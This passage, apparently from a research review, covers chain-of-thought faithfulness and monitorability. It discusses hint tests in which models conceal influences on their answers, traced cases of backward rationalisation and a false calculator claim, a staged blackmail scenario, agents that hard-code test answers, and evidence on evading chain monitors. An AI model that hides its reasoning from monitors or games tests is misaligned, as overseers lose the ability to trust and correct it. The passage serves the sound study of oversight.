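TPR is the share of real influences that the simulator detects, and FPR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly attributes to the hint. If TPR is 40% and FPR is 10%, the score is √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6. If every chain cited the hint as the cause of the answer, the score would be 0 because FPR would be 100%.

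Hase and Potts then trained models to write chains that help the simulator. Performance improved by about 35 points on hints, but by only about 2 points on more general changes, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The improvement did not extend to hints that argue against an option instead of for it. During training, the model rewrote its failed chains to state the hint's influence outright, so it may have learned only to credit suggestions it had followed, rather than to report whatever influenced it.

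### Hints too simple to need a mention

A model, like a person, can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without working anything out. METR argues that such a hint need not appear in the chain because the model can process it in one pass, so a low disclosure rate for simple hints is weak evidence of how often chains disclose influences that take several steps to work out.

To test this, METR first repeated Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results within the margin of error. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only those a model failed in all ten attempts. If the model solved such a problem with a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint. METR wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a sentence of placeholder Latin. The sentence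 has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056.

METR measured each hint's difficulty by how often a model could work out the hint when it had to reply immediately. A hint counted as trivial if the model succeeded at least 99% of the time, and as requiring a chain if it succeeded at most 1%. The three hint types METR copied from Anthropic (the professor, the metadata and the grading rule) were trivial for every model tested.

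How often the chains counted as faithful depended on the definition. A strict definition requires the model to acknowledge the hint in its chain, while a relaxed one requires only that the chain show every major step of working the hint out. METR illustrates this with the hint "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In the imagined chain, the model recalls a dream about multiplying 8 by 2, then wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. This chain fails the strict definition because it gives a false source for the sum, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows the sum.

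Even with complex hints, models were not reliably faithful in the strict sense, but they almost always were in the relaxed sense. Among 21,272 runs with hints that required a chain, METR found only three that were plausibly unfaithful. In one unfaithful run that it prints, the hint was the length of the same Latin sentence, 54, plus 59. The chain covers only the original mathematics problem, but the model then answers 113, the sum given by the hint.

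The three cases in 21,272 are less impressive than they look. If a model can't work out a hint without writing, and then gets the answer the hint gives, the working has to be in the chain in some form. METR's new finding is that this working was nearly always readable. The runs were also far from independent, since they reused about a hundred hints, many built from the same templates. Because models often ignored the hints, METR used an unusual prompt that pushed them to try every approach, which may have made them write more about the hints than they otherwise would.

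Given METR's result, the earlier rates of 25% and 39% describe influences that a model can absorb in one pass, at least for the hint types that METR copied. They are not estimates of how often a chain hides a long calculation. But simple influences are common and can matter a great deal. METR gives the example of a model that reviews job applications and takes an applicant's protected characteristics into account. The doctor's line in the medical question is equally simple, since following it requires only copying an organ from the prompt.

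Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models, including some from 2026. For each model, they chose 60 questions that it usually answered correctly and added a hint pointing to a wrong answer to each. A simple hint gave the letter directly. A complex one might give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A as 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C.

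Every model gave the hinted answer more often with a simple hint than with no hint, even counting only the responses that didn't mention the hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was at most 5 points. Dhoot and Hao acknowledge that some of this drop may be because models followed complex hints less often. The developers of the commercial models withhold the raw chains and provide summaries, which could have left out some mentions of the hint.

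This measure combines how often a model follows a hint with how often it then fails to mention the hint. A model that follows 80% of hints and conceals 10% of those cases would score 8 points before subtracting the baseline, and so would a model that follows 10% and conceals 80%. Dhoot and Hao report the two rates separately, and models rank differently on each. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but had a roughly average concealment rate, while GPT-5.5 followed them moderately often and had the highest concealment rate. In a further test with several kinds of puzzle as hints, no combination of model and puzzle had a concealment rate above 30%, even where the model could solve the puzzle without writing. Models therefore often mention a hint even when they could leave it out of the chain.

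### Omitting a cause and inventing one

Disclosure tests usually count a chain as "unfaithful" if it leaves out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that such a chain may only be incomplete, because a model's computation involves many things at once and any short account of it in words has to leave some out. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains that ended in the hinted answer didn't mention the hint. But other tests on the same chains, such as replacing the chain with dots, showed that some of them did affect the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, erasing a step from the model's weights changed the answer for at least half of the chains they could examine.

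They also separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain, and found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer partly by changing the argument in the chain. A low disclosure rate is therefore not evidence that the chain has no effect on the answer.

Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many chains per question and measured the chance that at least one chain in *k* mentions the hint, given that *c* of the *n* sampled chains with a hinted answer do:

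$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled chains mentions the hint reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16 for Gemma-3-4B, but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that many omissions are due to a tight token limit. But this chance rises with *k* whenever a mention is possible at all. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 chains would include at least one mention 89% of the time, but the single chain a user normally reads would still omit the professor 87% of the time. More samples barely helped with hints in metadata or marked by black squares, so those influences went mostly unmentioned even by this generous measure.

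A chain that gives a film a false release date to justify a preferred answer is still worse than one that only omits a cause, because it also misinforms the reader about the film. But a fact-checker could catch the false date, while checking the chain about the kidneys against a medical graph would not reveal the doctor's line.

Despite the disagreement over rates, the hint tests show that a chain can meet the definition, by being coherent and following the domain's concepts and relations, and still leave out a cause of the answer. Researchers can detect that cause by comparing answers with and without the hint, but only because they put the hint there. An influence that nobody thought to vary would go unnoticed, as the preference for "yes" or "no" did until someone asked the questions in reverse.

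## Comparing the chain with the model's internal computation

Hint tests compare a chain with the model's behaviour. Researchers with access to the model's activations can instead compare the chain with the computation that produced the answer. To do this, they have to find concepts in the activations and then work out which ones the model uses.

### Finding a concept and changing it

At every token position, a transformer keeps a list of thousands of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds to its values. At the first layer the list encodes little more than the current token, and at the last layer it determines the model's prediction of the next token. The lists in between are also called hidden states.

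A probe, like the ones that Ye, Xu and colleagues trained to study their arithmetic model, is a classifier that reads a property from these numbers. A simple one has the form

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For the medical question, a researcher could record activations from many prompts and adjust *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 whenever the diagnosis is kidney disease and close to 0 otherwise.

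A successful probe does not show that the model uses the concept. Suppose a network stores the diagnosis in two numbers that always agree, but later layers read only the second. A probe on the first number would be right every time, yet changing it would not affect the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a record to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without influencing it.

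Researchers test whether a model uses a concept by changing its activations and letting it continue. They can remove a pattern (ablation), copy one in from another run (patching) or add one (steering). Anthropic asked its model Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the activations contained a pattern for "soccer". When the researchers replaced it with an equally strong pattern for "rugby", Claude named rugby, so the pattern influenced the answer and didn't just record Claude's choice.

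### A cosine worked out backwards

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such interventions in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to check chains written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They trained a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced each other and the output. They then inhibited features in the original model to test whether the effects matched the graph.

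One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model can therefore take an intermediate step without writing it down. The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

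They then traced three written chains:

- **√0.64.** The model found the square root of 64 internally, as its chain implied.
- **cos(23423), without a hint.** The model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation.
- **cos(23423), with a hint.** The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally and then wrote 0.8 as the cosine.

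In the third case, inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer in the prompt, the model wrote chains that ended at the new suggestion. Changing the suggestion in the square-root problem did not change the final answer, although the model sometimes wavered before reaching it.

The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so 0.8 happens to be correct to one decimal place, and a reader who checked the step with a calculator might well accept it. The chain is also coherent, because 0.8 × 5 does equal 4. The answer may depend on the chain too, because a model that read 0.6 in place of 0.8 might well answer 3. But the chain misrepresents the order of the computation, because it presents 4 as the result of multiplying 0.8 by 5 when the model had worked backward from 4 to get 0.8.

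This is strong evidence that backward reasoning can happen, but it doesn't show how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues traced only these three chains, and chose prompts for which they already had a clear guess about the mechanism. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Even a successful graph covers only a small part of the computation, so the model could have done the calculation that is missing from the graph in the second case.

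The method also can't explain why the model attended to the hint, though the graphs can show what it did with the suggested 4. Attention determines which earlier positions the model reads from, and the graphs take the attention pattern as given.

### Concepts shared by a chain and a direct answer

Tracing individual chains is slow. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Wang and colleagues who developed CASE) automated a simpler comparison. They tested five open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, on four datasets covering school arithmetic, logic and two kinds of science question.

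Each model answers every question twice, once directly and once after writing a chain. The researchers record the activations at the answer position in both runs. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, to list the concepts active in each run. Because both runs use the same dictionary, they can see which concepts appear in both.

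To test whether the shared concepts matter, they subtract them from the direct run and measure how much less probable the answer becomes:

$$r' = r - W_{\text{dec}}(a \odot m), \qquad \Delta p = P(\hat y \mid r) - P(\hat y \mid r')$$

Here *r* is the original activation vector, *a* holds the strength of each concept, and *m* is 1 for shared concepts and 0 for the rest. *W*<sub>dec</sub> turns concepts back into activations, and *ŷ* is the model's answer. If the probability of the answer falls from 0.90 to 0.30, Δ*p* is 0.60. A value near zero means that removing the shared concepts changed the probability very little.

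In Qwen3-8B on the logic questions, removing the shared concepts had 96% of the effect of removing every active concept, and in Qwen3-1.7B it had 90%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared concepts had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the overall size of the change.

The overlap between the two runs was a poor predictor of this effect. When the overlap was above the median, the chance of an above-median Δ*p* was about 54%, compared with 50% by chance alone. The effect also varied across layers and usually peaked between the middle and the end of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, it could differ by 0.3 between adjacent layers. Wang and colleagues suggest reporting either the average over layers or the peak, but the peak describes only the layer most favourable to the model.

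They call Δ*p* a measure of faithfulness, which is too strong a claim. Suppose the doctor's line decides the medical answer, and the model writes about the kidneys only afterwards. Concepts related to kidney disease would be active and support the answer in both runs, so Δ*p* could be high even though the chain omits the doctor. A high Δ*p* shows that two ways of reaching an answer rely on the same concepts, which we should also expect if the model settled the answer first and wrote the chain to fit.

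The choice of questions makes this more likely. Wang and colleagues include only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain. They do this to keep gains in accuracy from distorting the measure, but the restriction also excludes every question for which the model needed its chain to reach its answer.

The researchers found that some shared concepts with a large effect never appear in the chain's words. In a logic question about Chinese folk art, for example, a shared feature halfway through Gemma-2-9B responded to exam-style text and Chinese-to-English translation, neither of which the chain mentions. They suggest that the feature connects Chinese concepts to English ones. But the dataset consists of translated Chinese exam questions, so the feature may simply have responded to their style.

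### Concepts the model could have written but did not

A chain may leave a concept out because no word fits it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model writes later:

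$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

*h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *h*<sub>final,t′</sub> is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 prompts separates a general readiness to say a word from the word's use in one context. Multiplying an activation by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and then applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few such words can describe.

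The lens showed words that were in neither the prompt nor the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". In another test, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed both the capital to Beijing and the currency to the yuan, so different computations used the same pattern.

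At any moment the J-space contains only a few dozen concepts, and it makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed its most active contents throughout the text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. Damage of any kind might affect the hardest tasks first, however. The swaps are better evidence that the model reasons with these concepts, because each swap produced the answer that fits the new concept.

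The lens misses some of the concepts it is designed to find. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. Much of what the model does also bypasses the J-space. For example, after the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", Claude named French as the language of a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

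These results show that a chain can leave out steps that would have been easy to state. Zaman and Srivastava argued that any short account in words has to leave out much of the computation. That is true of most of the activity here, but it doesn't explain the omission of "spider", a common word that the model could readily have produced.

Leaving out "spider" does little harm, because a reader can supply the missing step, but other omissions can mislead. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and came across material it could have used to blackmail an executive. It never did, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. A chain that contained only moral reasons for the good behaviour could be coherent and still leave out part of the cause, the suspicion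 of a test.

### Is reasoning in the hidden states?

Wang, who argues for locating reasoning in hidden states, sets out three hypotheses about what drives multi-step reasoning. The table gives the main evidence for each and its weakness.

| Hypothesis | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| H1: changes in hidden states | Probes can predict whether an answer will be right before the model has written the relevant steps; steering a few features can improve reasoning without a chain | A probe doesn't show use, and steering may also change the amount of computation |
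| H2: the written chain | Systems that must pass their steps to a solver or search tool depend on what the steps say | Ordinary chains often omit influences on the answer |
| H0: extra computation in any form | Filler tokens and repeated attempts can raise accuracy | This doesn't explain why particular hidden states matter |

Wang concludes that H1 is the best default. Some of the evidence comes from models that feed their hidden states back into themselves without writing words. These models show that a network can be trained to reason this way, but an ordinary model has to turn its last layer's output into a token before it continues.

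Many experiments can't distinguish the hypotheses because they change several things at once. Prompting a model to write a chain, for example, changes the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation. Wang therefore proposes six conditions. Here they are applied to the problem in which Maya gives away 10 of her 36 pens:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The model solves the problem as usual |
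| Change to the text | "Leaves 26" becomes "leaves 28" |
| Control for the text | A phrase of similar length changes, but no number does |
| Change to the hidden state | The internal pattern for 26 becomes the one for 28 |
| Control for the hidden state | The activations change by the same amount in an unrelated direction |
| Extra computation | The model gets more tokens or attempts, with no other change |

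H2 gains support if changing the text alters the answer and the control change does not. The same result from changing the hidden state supports H1. H0 gains support if extra computation alone reproduces most of the improvement from the other methods. The design also checks whether the hidden states settle on an answer before the text does. Wang would give up H1 as the default if well-matched experiments repeatedly favoured changes to the text, or if extra computation explained the gains.

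Wang then compared methods that work through the text, the hidden states or extra computation, at equal cost.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Best method | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum (school arithmetic) | Ordinary | Hidden states | 1.9 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | A written search plan is required | Text | 2.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Heavy search | Extra computation | 3.4 |
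| HumanEval+ (programming) | Mixed | None clearly | 0.6 |

Keeping a chosen hidden state and corrupting the text worked 4.9 points better than the reverse on the arithmetic problems and 1.9 points worse on HotpotQA. These results fit Wang's view that which one matters more depends on the task, but the differences are small, and the text was bound to matter on HotpotQA because success there depended by design on the written plan. "Latent" reasoning is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for problems like school arithmetic, but the title's unqualified claim that reasoning is "not the chain of thought" goes beyond the results.

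One objection to H1 is that a long computation has to pass through the written tokens, because a single forward pass has a fixed depth. Wang largely accepts this for tasks that require explicit intermediate steps.

So the two views are compatible for long problems. The computation between one token and the next happens in the hidden states, and the tokens carry forward results that would otherwise be lost. The reply shows that such a computation depends on the tokens, but not that the tokens mean the same thing to the model as to a reader.

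### When the test changes the mechanism

All the causal evidence in this section comes from changing something and watching what the model does next. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Schrödinger's CoT* that the change itself can make a model switch to a different mechanism.

Researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers, and they put its chains into a standard form. For 111 + 435, the chain contains "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". If the second 511 is changed to 611, a model that relies on the chain should write 641 next. GPT-OSS-20B followed the altered number at this step in only 21.1% of 256 problems, and in an average of 39.3% across five steps.

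The edit also creates a contradiction, because the chain now has 511 in one place and 611 in the next, so this result does not by itself show that the model mostly ignores its steps. The model used the new number in every case when Kang and colleagues changed both copies, but usually used another source when the copies conflicted.

To see how the model avoided the altered number, the researchers recorded attention patterns from 20 other addition problems with unedited chains and imposed them on the edited chains. The model then followed the altered number 73.3% of the time. The rate was only 14.7% when the imposed patterns came from edited chains, so the increase was not just an effect of imposing a pattern from another problem. The model apparently reads the previous number normally but redirects its attention when that number looks wrong.

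The model mostly followed the altered number when the researchers inserted it into the activations between layers 5 and 19, but not when they inserted it earlier. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check for inconsistencies and that later insertions bypass this check.

The 73.3% rate doesn't measure how much the model naturally relies on this step, because imposing an attention pattern is another intervention and may prevent the model from comparing the two copies of 511. At the step that copies the final sum, imposing unedited patterns lowered the rate instead of raising it. The model can also do this task without a chain, so it has another source for the answer, which it might not have on a harder problem.

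The objection most weakens findings that a step has no effect. If the answer stays the same after an edit, the model may have switched to a backup, so the editing tests can underestimate how much a model relies on an undisturbed chain. Similarly, Δ*p* may be low because other concepts took over from the ones that the researchers removed. Wang's controls rule out general disturbance as an explanation, but they don't rule out a switch that only the targeted change would trigger.

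Findings that a concept does have an effect are more reliable, but they can still be misleading. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a normally unimportant representation activated a dormant pathway. Random damage could stop a model from outputting "Austin", but it is very unlikely to make it output "Sacramento". The swap therefore shows that the model can use its internal representation of the state to find a capital. It doesn't show how much the original answer depended on that route, because the graph also contained the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

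Probes avoid the objection because they only read the activations, but this also means they can't show whether the model uses what they find. The best evidence comes from agreement between methods that disturb the model in different ways. In the cosine example, the graph predicted that the model had worked backwards from the suggested 4, and inhibiting the relevant features supported the prediction. Changing the suggestion in the prompt then changed where the chain ended. This last test didn't edit the activations or the chain directly, so neither an unnatural activation nor a contradiction in the chain can explain its result.

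## When a model needs its chain, and training it to rely on one

GPT-OSS-20B could ignore an altered number in its chain because it could do the addition without writing anything down. How much an answer relies on the chain therefore depends partly on the problem and partly on what the model has learned in training to do without a chain.

### Problems that need their steps in order

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4. The ball moves to position 3, stays there, and then moves to position 4. A model that can write out intermediate steps records the ball's position after each swap, so every step is easy however long the sequence gets.

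A model that must answer immediately has to do all its computation in one pass through its layers. It can work in parallel, with some layers combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, later layers combining the pairs into fours, and so on. Ten rounds cover 1,024 swaps, and 20 rounds cover about a million. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the sequence while the number of layers stays the same, so this method fails beyond some length.

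A fixed-depth shortcut probably doesn't exist either. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that without a chain, a transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. The same limit applies to a transformer with dots. Tracking the ball under five cups is outside TC⁰ unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Their paper *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the source of the proof that Nwadike and colleagues cite, shows that how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps depends on how many it writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can track the ball and solve any other problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve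 in one pass through the input. If the number of steps can be any polynomial in the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The last two results assume idealised attention and a small change to how the network rescales its activations.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assume instead that each number in the network has a fixed number of bits. Without a chain, such a transformer is weaker still and cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. With *T* written steps, it can compute anything a circuit of *T* logic gates can, because it can write out the gates' values one by one. In this proof, the network's width can grow slowly with the input length, and each length can have a different network.

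Both papers describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so neither gives the length at which a particular model fails. A network with a hundred layers could handle any sequence of swaps it would meet in practice, if training had taught it the pairing method. The theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

The proofs also don't guarantee that a person can read the chain. In one proof the chain is a log of a machine's moves, and in the other it is a string of gate values. A model tracking the ball could write "well" for the first cup, "so" for the second and "hmm" for the third. A reader would mistake these words for hesitation, but deleting the last one would remove the model's record of where the ball is.

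### How much models can do without writing

The simplest way to measure how much a model needs its chain is to compare its accuracy with and without one. If a model solves 90 of 100 problems when it writes a chain and 30 when it has to answer immediately, it needed the chain for at least 60 of the 90.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) applies this idea to misbehaviour. It distinguishes chains that rationalise an answer from chains that carry out part of the computation. When the bad behaviour was hard enough to require a chain, models revealed it, and they learned to hide it only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people. METR found a similar result with complex hints. No-chain capability, meaning how well a model answers when it can't write a chain, therefore gives a rough idea of how much it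 could do without a monitor seeing it.

That capability is growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI found that no-chain reasoning improves with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity in the base model (the model before reinforcement learning and other later training).

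The logarithm of a model's perplexity is its average surprise per token, so a lower value means better predictions:

$$\log \text{perplexity} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where *x*ₜ is the *t*-th of *T* tokens. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives values measured on the company's own code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that started to produce new results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token (its geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

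The connection probably exists because models predict the next token without a chain. To predict what follows "17 × 23 =" in a document, a base model has to produce the start of the product without writing any intermediate steps, so training for lower perplexity rewards it for doing more in each pass. According to the same post, writing a chain does not lower perplexity, although it greatly expands what a model can do.

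Architecture could affect how much a model needs its chain through depth, which Hashim describes as how far a model can think in a single step (*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026). In September 2026, the press reported that OpenAI was using "recurrent depth" in Astra. A model with recurrent depth runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, which adds serial steps that leave no text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's most advanced models, including Astra, is less than twice that of GPT-4 (IT之家, *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议*, 2026).

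In the theorems' terms, doubling the depth changes little, because the depth is still fixed and a chain of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 passes in a row. Doubling could matter more in practice, since many useful tasks may need only slightly more serial work than one pass of GPT-4 allowed. Pachocki added that chain monitoring is fragile and getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an online commentary, attributes the same position to OpenAI and describes Astra as much better than its predecessor at working without a chain. The November study, however, includes some architectural changes among the causes of better reasoning without a chain.

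OpenAI's second proxy is how well a model can alter what it writes in its chain. The study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase this ability.

OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains. Инк reports that in some tests, models with more control over their chains were no better at evading a monitor. No-chain capability has a similar weakness as a measure of reliance, because a model that could skip its chain may still use it, just as a student who can do a sum mentally may still work it out on paper and trust the written answer.

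### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

To judge a chain that a model has actually written, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask how information gets from the prompt *P* to the answer *A*. In a faithful case it passes through the chain *C*, which they divide into three requirements:

- **Sufficiency.** *H*(*A* | *C*) is low, so someone who has read the chain has little doubt about the answer.
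- **Completeness.** *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero, so the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the chain is known.
- **Necessity.** Changing the chain changes the answer.

*H* is entropy, the amount of uncertainty, here in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit and a certain outcome has none. *I* is the uncertainty that the prompt removes:

$$I(P; A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C)$$

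Suppose the doctor's line in the medical question names the kidneys in half of the prompts and the thyroid in the other half, and the prompts are otherwise identical. Suppose also that the model always diagnoses a disease of the organ the doctor names. The measures then depend on what the model writes before its diagnosis.

| What the chain contains | *H*(*A* given *C*) | *H*(*A* given *P* and *C*) | Added by the prompt |
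|---|---|---|---|
| General remarks about anaemia that favour neither organ | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| The doctor's suspicion, stated openly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Physiology that supports the suspected organ, with no mention of the doctor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first chain omits the hint, so the missing bit has to come from the prompt. The second states the hint, so the prompt adds nothing. The third chain also scores zero, although it doesn't reveal the doctor's influence at all. Jia and colleagues describe completeness as capturing all the prompt information that bears on the answer, but their formula only measures whether the chain is enough to predict the answer, and a chain can meet that condition by stating the answer.

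A value of zero bits doesn't show that the model needs its chain either, because the model might state the doctor's suspicion in the chain and still take the answer directly from the prompt.

Researchers can't calculate these quantities exactly for real models, so Jia and colleagues use substitutes. For sufficiency, a separate model reads the chain alone, and its uncertainty about the answer is the score. For completeness, they block the answer tokens from attending to the prompt, as the mask in CASE does, and measure how far the model's probabilities move:

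$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_{a} p(a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a)}{p'(a)}$$

If the model gives "kidney disease" a probability of 0.99 with the prompt and 0.5 without it, and "thyroid disease" gets the remaining probability in each case, the divergence between the two distributions is 0.92 bits. Blocking the chain instead of the prompt measures the chain's necessity.

They also use gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change to each token's internal representation would affect the model's confidence in its answer. The chain's share of the total effect measures necessity, and the prompt's share measures shortcuts. Because each share is a sum over tokens, a long chain can have a large share just because it has more tokens. If every token mattered equally, a 900-token chain after a 100-token prompt would have about 90% of the total.

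Jia and colleagues checked the measures on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures ranked Qwen as more faithful, as expected, but the divergence measure of necessity ranked DeepSeek higher. This is useful evidence against the divergence measure but weaker evidence for the others, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would order two models correctly half of the time.

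### What an observer needs from a chain

Someone who oversees an AI agent may only need to know whether it is about to cheat on a test, rather than how its whole computation works. Monitorability is how well an observer, often another language model, can predict such a property of the agent's behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes reading chains for this purpose as promising but fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

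*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes three kinds of test. An intervention test changes something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether the observer can detect the effect. A process test is about how the model reached its result, such as whether it looked up an answer or worked it out. An outcome-property test is about the result itself, such as whether a program contains answers copied from its tests.

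Their score is the square of the geometric mean that Hase and Potts use, so a geometric mean of 0.6 becomes a score of 0.36. The team released the code for this score and most of its test data with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that observers who read the chain do better than those who see only the model's actions, and that longer chains are usually easier to monitor. Инк, citing OpenAI's earlier research, adds that a smaller model with a long chain can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation to run, so a company with millions of requests has a reason to choose the stronger model.

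A chain can be useful to an observer without being fully faithful. Suppose a programming agent writes, "The tests check only three inputs, so I'll return those three answers." An observer can stop the agent even if the chain omits how the model found the inputs or which line in the prompt gave it the idea. But if the chain leaves out the cheating, an observer can miss it even when the chain is otherwise accurate.

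Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) show in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a chain must contain some information about the output to be useful for monitoring, but that this is not sufficient. For example, the chain of "well", "so" and "hmm" determines where the ball is, but only an observer who knows the code can use it.

### When training rewards only the result

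In one of Jia and colleagues' training tasks, a model solves arithmetic problems, each with a hint in the prompt that is right 75% of the time. The model earns one point per correct answer, so copying every hint averages 0.75 points per problem, whatever it writes in its chain. A model that can solve only half of the problems itself therefore earns more by copying. It earns nothing extra for mentioning the hint, as in the training that Chen and colleagues studied.

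*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two further ways in which rewarding the output can change the chain. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also start to produce safe-looking chains. And because a safe-looking chain can make a safe-looking output more likely, rewarding the output reinforces the chain that preceded it. The reward here was for passing an inspection of the output, not for a correct answer.

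Rewarding correct answers does not always make chains worse. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can make them more monitorable. Training on excessively hard problems produced almost no gain in monitorability, and allowing longer texts during training sometimes reduced the gain even when accuracy rose. The greater danger is a reward that the model can earn without doing the intended work.

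*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a remedy for rewards of this kind. After an ordinary training run, a language model examines outputs with high and low rewards and writes eight candidate descriptions of what the reward seems to favour. A second run starts from the base model and generates chains with the best description in the prompt. It then trains the model on those chains with the description removed, so that the model learns to state the objective without being told. An observer can then learn what the model is trying to achieve if the description is accurate, but a wrong description could teach the model to state an objective it doesn't have.

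### Training the flow of information

Jia and colleagues keep the reward unchanged but change how the model learns from it. They compare four methods, all of which apply only during weight updates in training.

| Method | What changes during the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer tokens cannot attend to the prompt |
| Gradient mask | They can attend to the prompt, but learning cannot directly strengthen that connection |
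| CoT gradient | Only positions in the chain contribute directly to changes in the weights |
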